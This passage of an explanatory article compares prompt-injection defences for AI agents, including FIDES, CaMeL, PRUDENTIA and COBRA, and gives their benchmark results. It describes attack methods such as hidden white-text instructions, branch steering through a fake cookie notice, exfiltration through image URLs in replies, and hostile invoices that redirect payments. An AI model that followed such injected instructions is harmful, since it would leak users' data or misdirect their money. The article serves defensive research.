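The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that can delete or alter things without sending data out. It is meant only to prevent the most serious consequences and offers no formal guarantee. Conffab describes a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent with no access to private data could still deface a public website after reading a hostile comment.

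Applying the rule one session at a time also has a weakness, because text saved in an instruction file carries over into later sessions. A developer would have to count that file as untrustworthy input if an earlier session could have written to it after reading a stranger's document.

The rule offers little help with the assistants people want. Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads messages from various senders, searches the inbox and sends replies. An assistant that sends invoice totals to an accountant also has all three.

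### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks each assistant completed without attacks, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
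|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary planner with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with its rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES stopped the attacks but failed at many ordinary tasks, including nearly half of those in banking. When the researchers switched off its rules and relied only on hiding untrusted text in variables, 21 injections succeeded.

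The counts of zero include only attacks that violated the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES in the Slack tests, but the researchers discounted them after checking such cases by hand. In some cases, the policy had blocked the attacker's action and the benchmark had counted it anyway. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed some text without affecting what the assistant did. An attack that only made the assistant report a false invoice total would be discounted for this last reason.

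CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but acknowledged that prompt injection was not fully solved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs like CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on the benchmark by up to 30 per cent.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, consider that comparison unfair. The undefended assistant can take any action, as though a user had approved everything, while the defended one gets no approvals at all. They compared assistants that all ask for approval when their rules require it, and counted the requests. They also built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. Its planner knows the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that complies with them, and it has to justify opening a variable before doing so. These are the results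 with GPT-5:

| Assistant | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Same planner with labels and rules | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without asking for approval. The ordinary planner completed 72.3 per cent with unlimited approvals, which is about what an undefended assistant would complete. On this benchmark, the guarantees therefore had almost no effect on how many tasks were completed. But this result depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5 per cent of tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3 per cent.

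PRUDENTIA also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 4 to 6 cents, roughly four to ten times as much as with the ordinary planner under the same rules. That is still a small amount for a task like sending an invoice total, and the researchers had not tried to reduce it.

PRUDENTIA's developers did not measure attacks on AgentDojo. They reasoned that none could succeed, because the rules would block forbidden actions and a person would reject any harmful action sent for approval. The claim about human approval is much weaker than the claim about the rules, since people in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the planted commands. However, PRUDENTIA asks for approval so rarely that a user might read each request properly.

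Kolluri and colleagues measured attacks using WASP, a benchmark for assistants that use websites. Injections diverted the undefended assistant in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither required the planner to read what strangers had written.

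### When the steps depend on the file

Designs that hide untrusted text from the planner work best when the planner can decide what to do without reading it. Costa and colleagues found that this was possible for 95 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, though about half of those needed a quarantined model to extract or summarise something. In banking and Slack, the next step depended on untrusted data in more than 40 per cent of tasks. In many banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks because opening the file makes the planner's context untrusted.

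The same problem arises if the user asks the assistant to "pay this invoice" instead of "send the total from this invoice". The amount and the account number both come from the supplier, so a strict policy blocks the payment. A looser policy would let a hostile invoice determine which account receives the money. A company can avoid this for regular suppliers by keeping a trusted record of their bank details, but someone still has to check the first invoice from a new supplier.

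PRUDENTIA lets the user *endorse* a document, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces the number of requests but makes each one more consequential, because the endorsement covers the whole text, including any passage in tiny white type like the one in the Cowork theft. The assistant could then act on that passage without further approval. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data.

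### Assistants that operate a screen

An assistant that clicks and types needs to read untrusted content even more, because it normally examines the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write a plan for everything that might appear on the screen. A separate vision model then looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a login page is open, and the answers determine which part of the plan runs. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

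The researchers report that the design kept up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. For that figure, they allowed five attempts at each task and counted the task as completed if any attempt succeeded. On the first attempt, the rate was 28 per cent.

Writing the plan in advance stops hidden instructions from adding new actions, but an attacker can still influence which of the plan's branches runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Most plans for web tasks include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the assistant follows its plan, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having other models check what the vision model reported, but attacks got past both.

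Nine months later, members of the same team published a stronger defence called COBRA. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that rules about clicks can't work because the same click might open a preview or submit a payment. COBRA checks the web request or connector call that results from the click. Before the assistant looks at any page, the planner gives each branch a list of permitted sites, operations and values, and these permissions expire when the branch ends.

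The researchers ran the same 74 attacks against each system. 90.5 per cent succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 87.8 per cent against the earlier CaMeL design, and none against COBRA. COBRA wrongly blocked only four of 138 harmless runs. The researchers wrote this benchmark themselves, but COBRA also did well on four published ones.

Without a description of a website's operations, COBRA can only allow or block the whole site, so, like an ordinary allowlist, it doesn't stop attacks that misuse a permitted site. All 14 WASP attacks of this kind succeeded when COBRA had no description, and none succeeded when it had one. Few sites publish such descriptions, and automatically generated ones covered every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 website tasks.

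COBRA covers file work less completely because it inspects web traffic and connector calls, but not desktop programs that write directly to the disk or email programs that send mail by their own protocol. The fixed plan still limits which steps the assistant takes, but a company would need a sandbox to limit which files those programs can change.

COBRA also makes assistants less capable when the model stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 per cent of 361 computer tasks on its own and 38.8 per cent inside COBRA, with up to five attempts at each. A small vision model improved from 23.5 per cent alone to 36.8 per cent inside COBRA with GPT-5 writing its plans, because the stronger planner more than made up for the restrictions.

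### Writing the policy

All these guarantees depend on rules that someone has to write. The CaMeL paper lists the need to write them as an important limitation, along with fatigue from repeated approval requests. Willison says he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires users to think about security policies, because he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field. An office worker asking an assistant to send an invoice total to the accountant is unlikely to do better.

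Some labels could come from existing records. For instance, a program can treat an email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it. A model can also write the rules from the user's request, as COBRA's planner does. Zingrillo and colleagues compared 30 sets of these rules with rules they had written by hand, and 28 were correct. Of the other two, one was too strict and one would have allowed an unauthorised operation. A model that writes rules without reading untrusted text is safe from injected instructions, but it can still misunderstand the user.

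Strict rules can also make an assistant tedious to use. When a user asked COBRA to dispatch an order to the customer's saved address, it asked the user to supply the address. COBRA completed 10 of 11 such tasks when a simulated user typed in the missing value, but none when the simulated user told it to use the saved record. Stopping was safe, but people use assistants partly to avoid looking up such details.

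A rule can also permit an action that leaks data. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless, so FIDES doesn't check it. But a reply can contain an image whose address includes stolen text, like the Teams messages in the Copilot Cowork attack. If one quarantined model reads all twelve invoices, a hostile invoice could make it write the other eleven suppliers' prices into such an address. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply the rules to replies too, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list links in replies among the outputs a secure design must control.

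### Use in products

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that assistants such as Codex, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's computer-use tool relied on people to confirm consequential actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved many of those decisions to classifiers, which are faster but, unlike a label check, can misjudge an action. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES, so other developers can build on it. Archestra, a software vendor, discusses the two-model design in an account of building its own product and says it first tried every existing approach.

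Some products get part of the benefit by removing features. In tests by Niu and colleagues with GPT-5.4, the overall attack success rate was 70 per cent on OpenClaw and 22 per cent on SeClaw. The rate was lower on SeClaw partly because it leaves out features that attackers could use, such as plugins bundled with skills. OpenAI takes the same approach by giving Dots read-only connections while they look for work on their own. This requires no labels or interpreter, but the assistant can't send the accountant anything until the user gives it a task.
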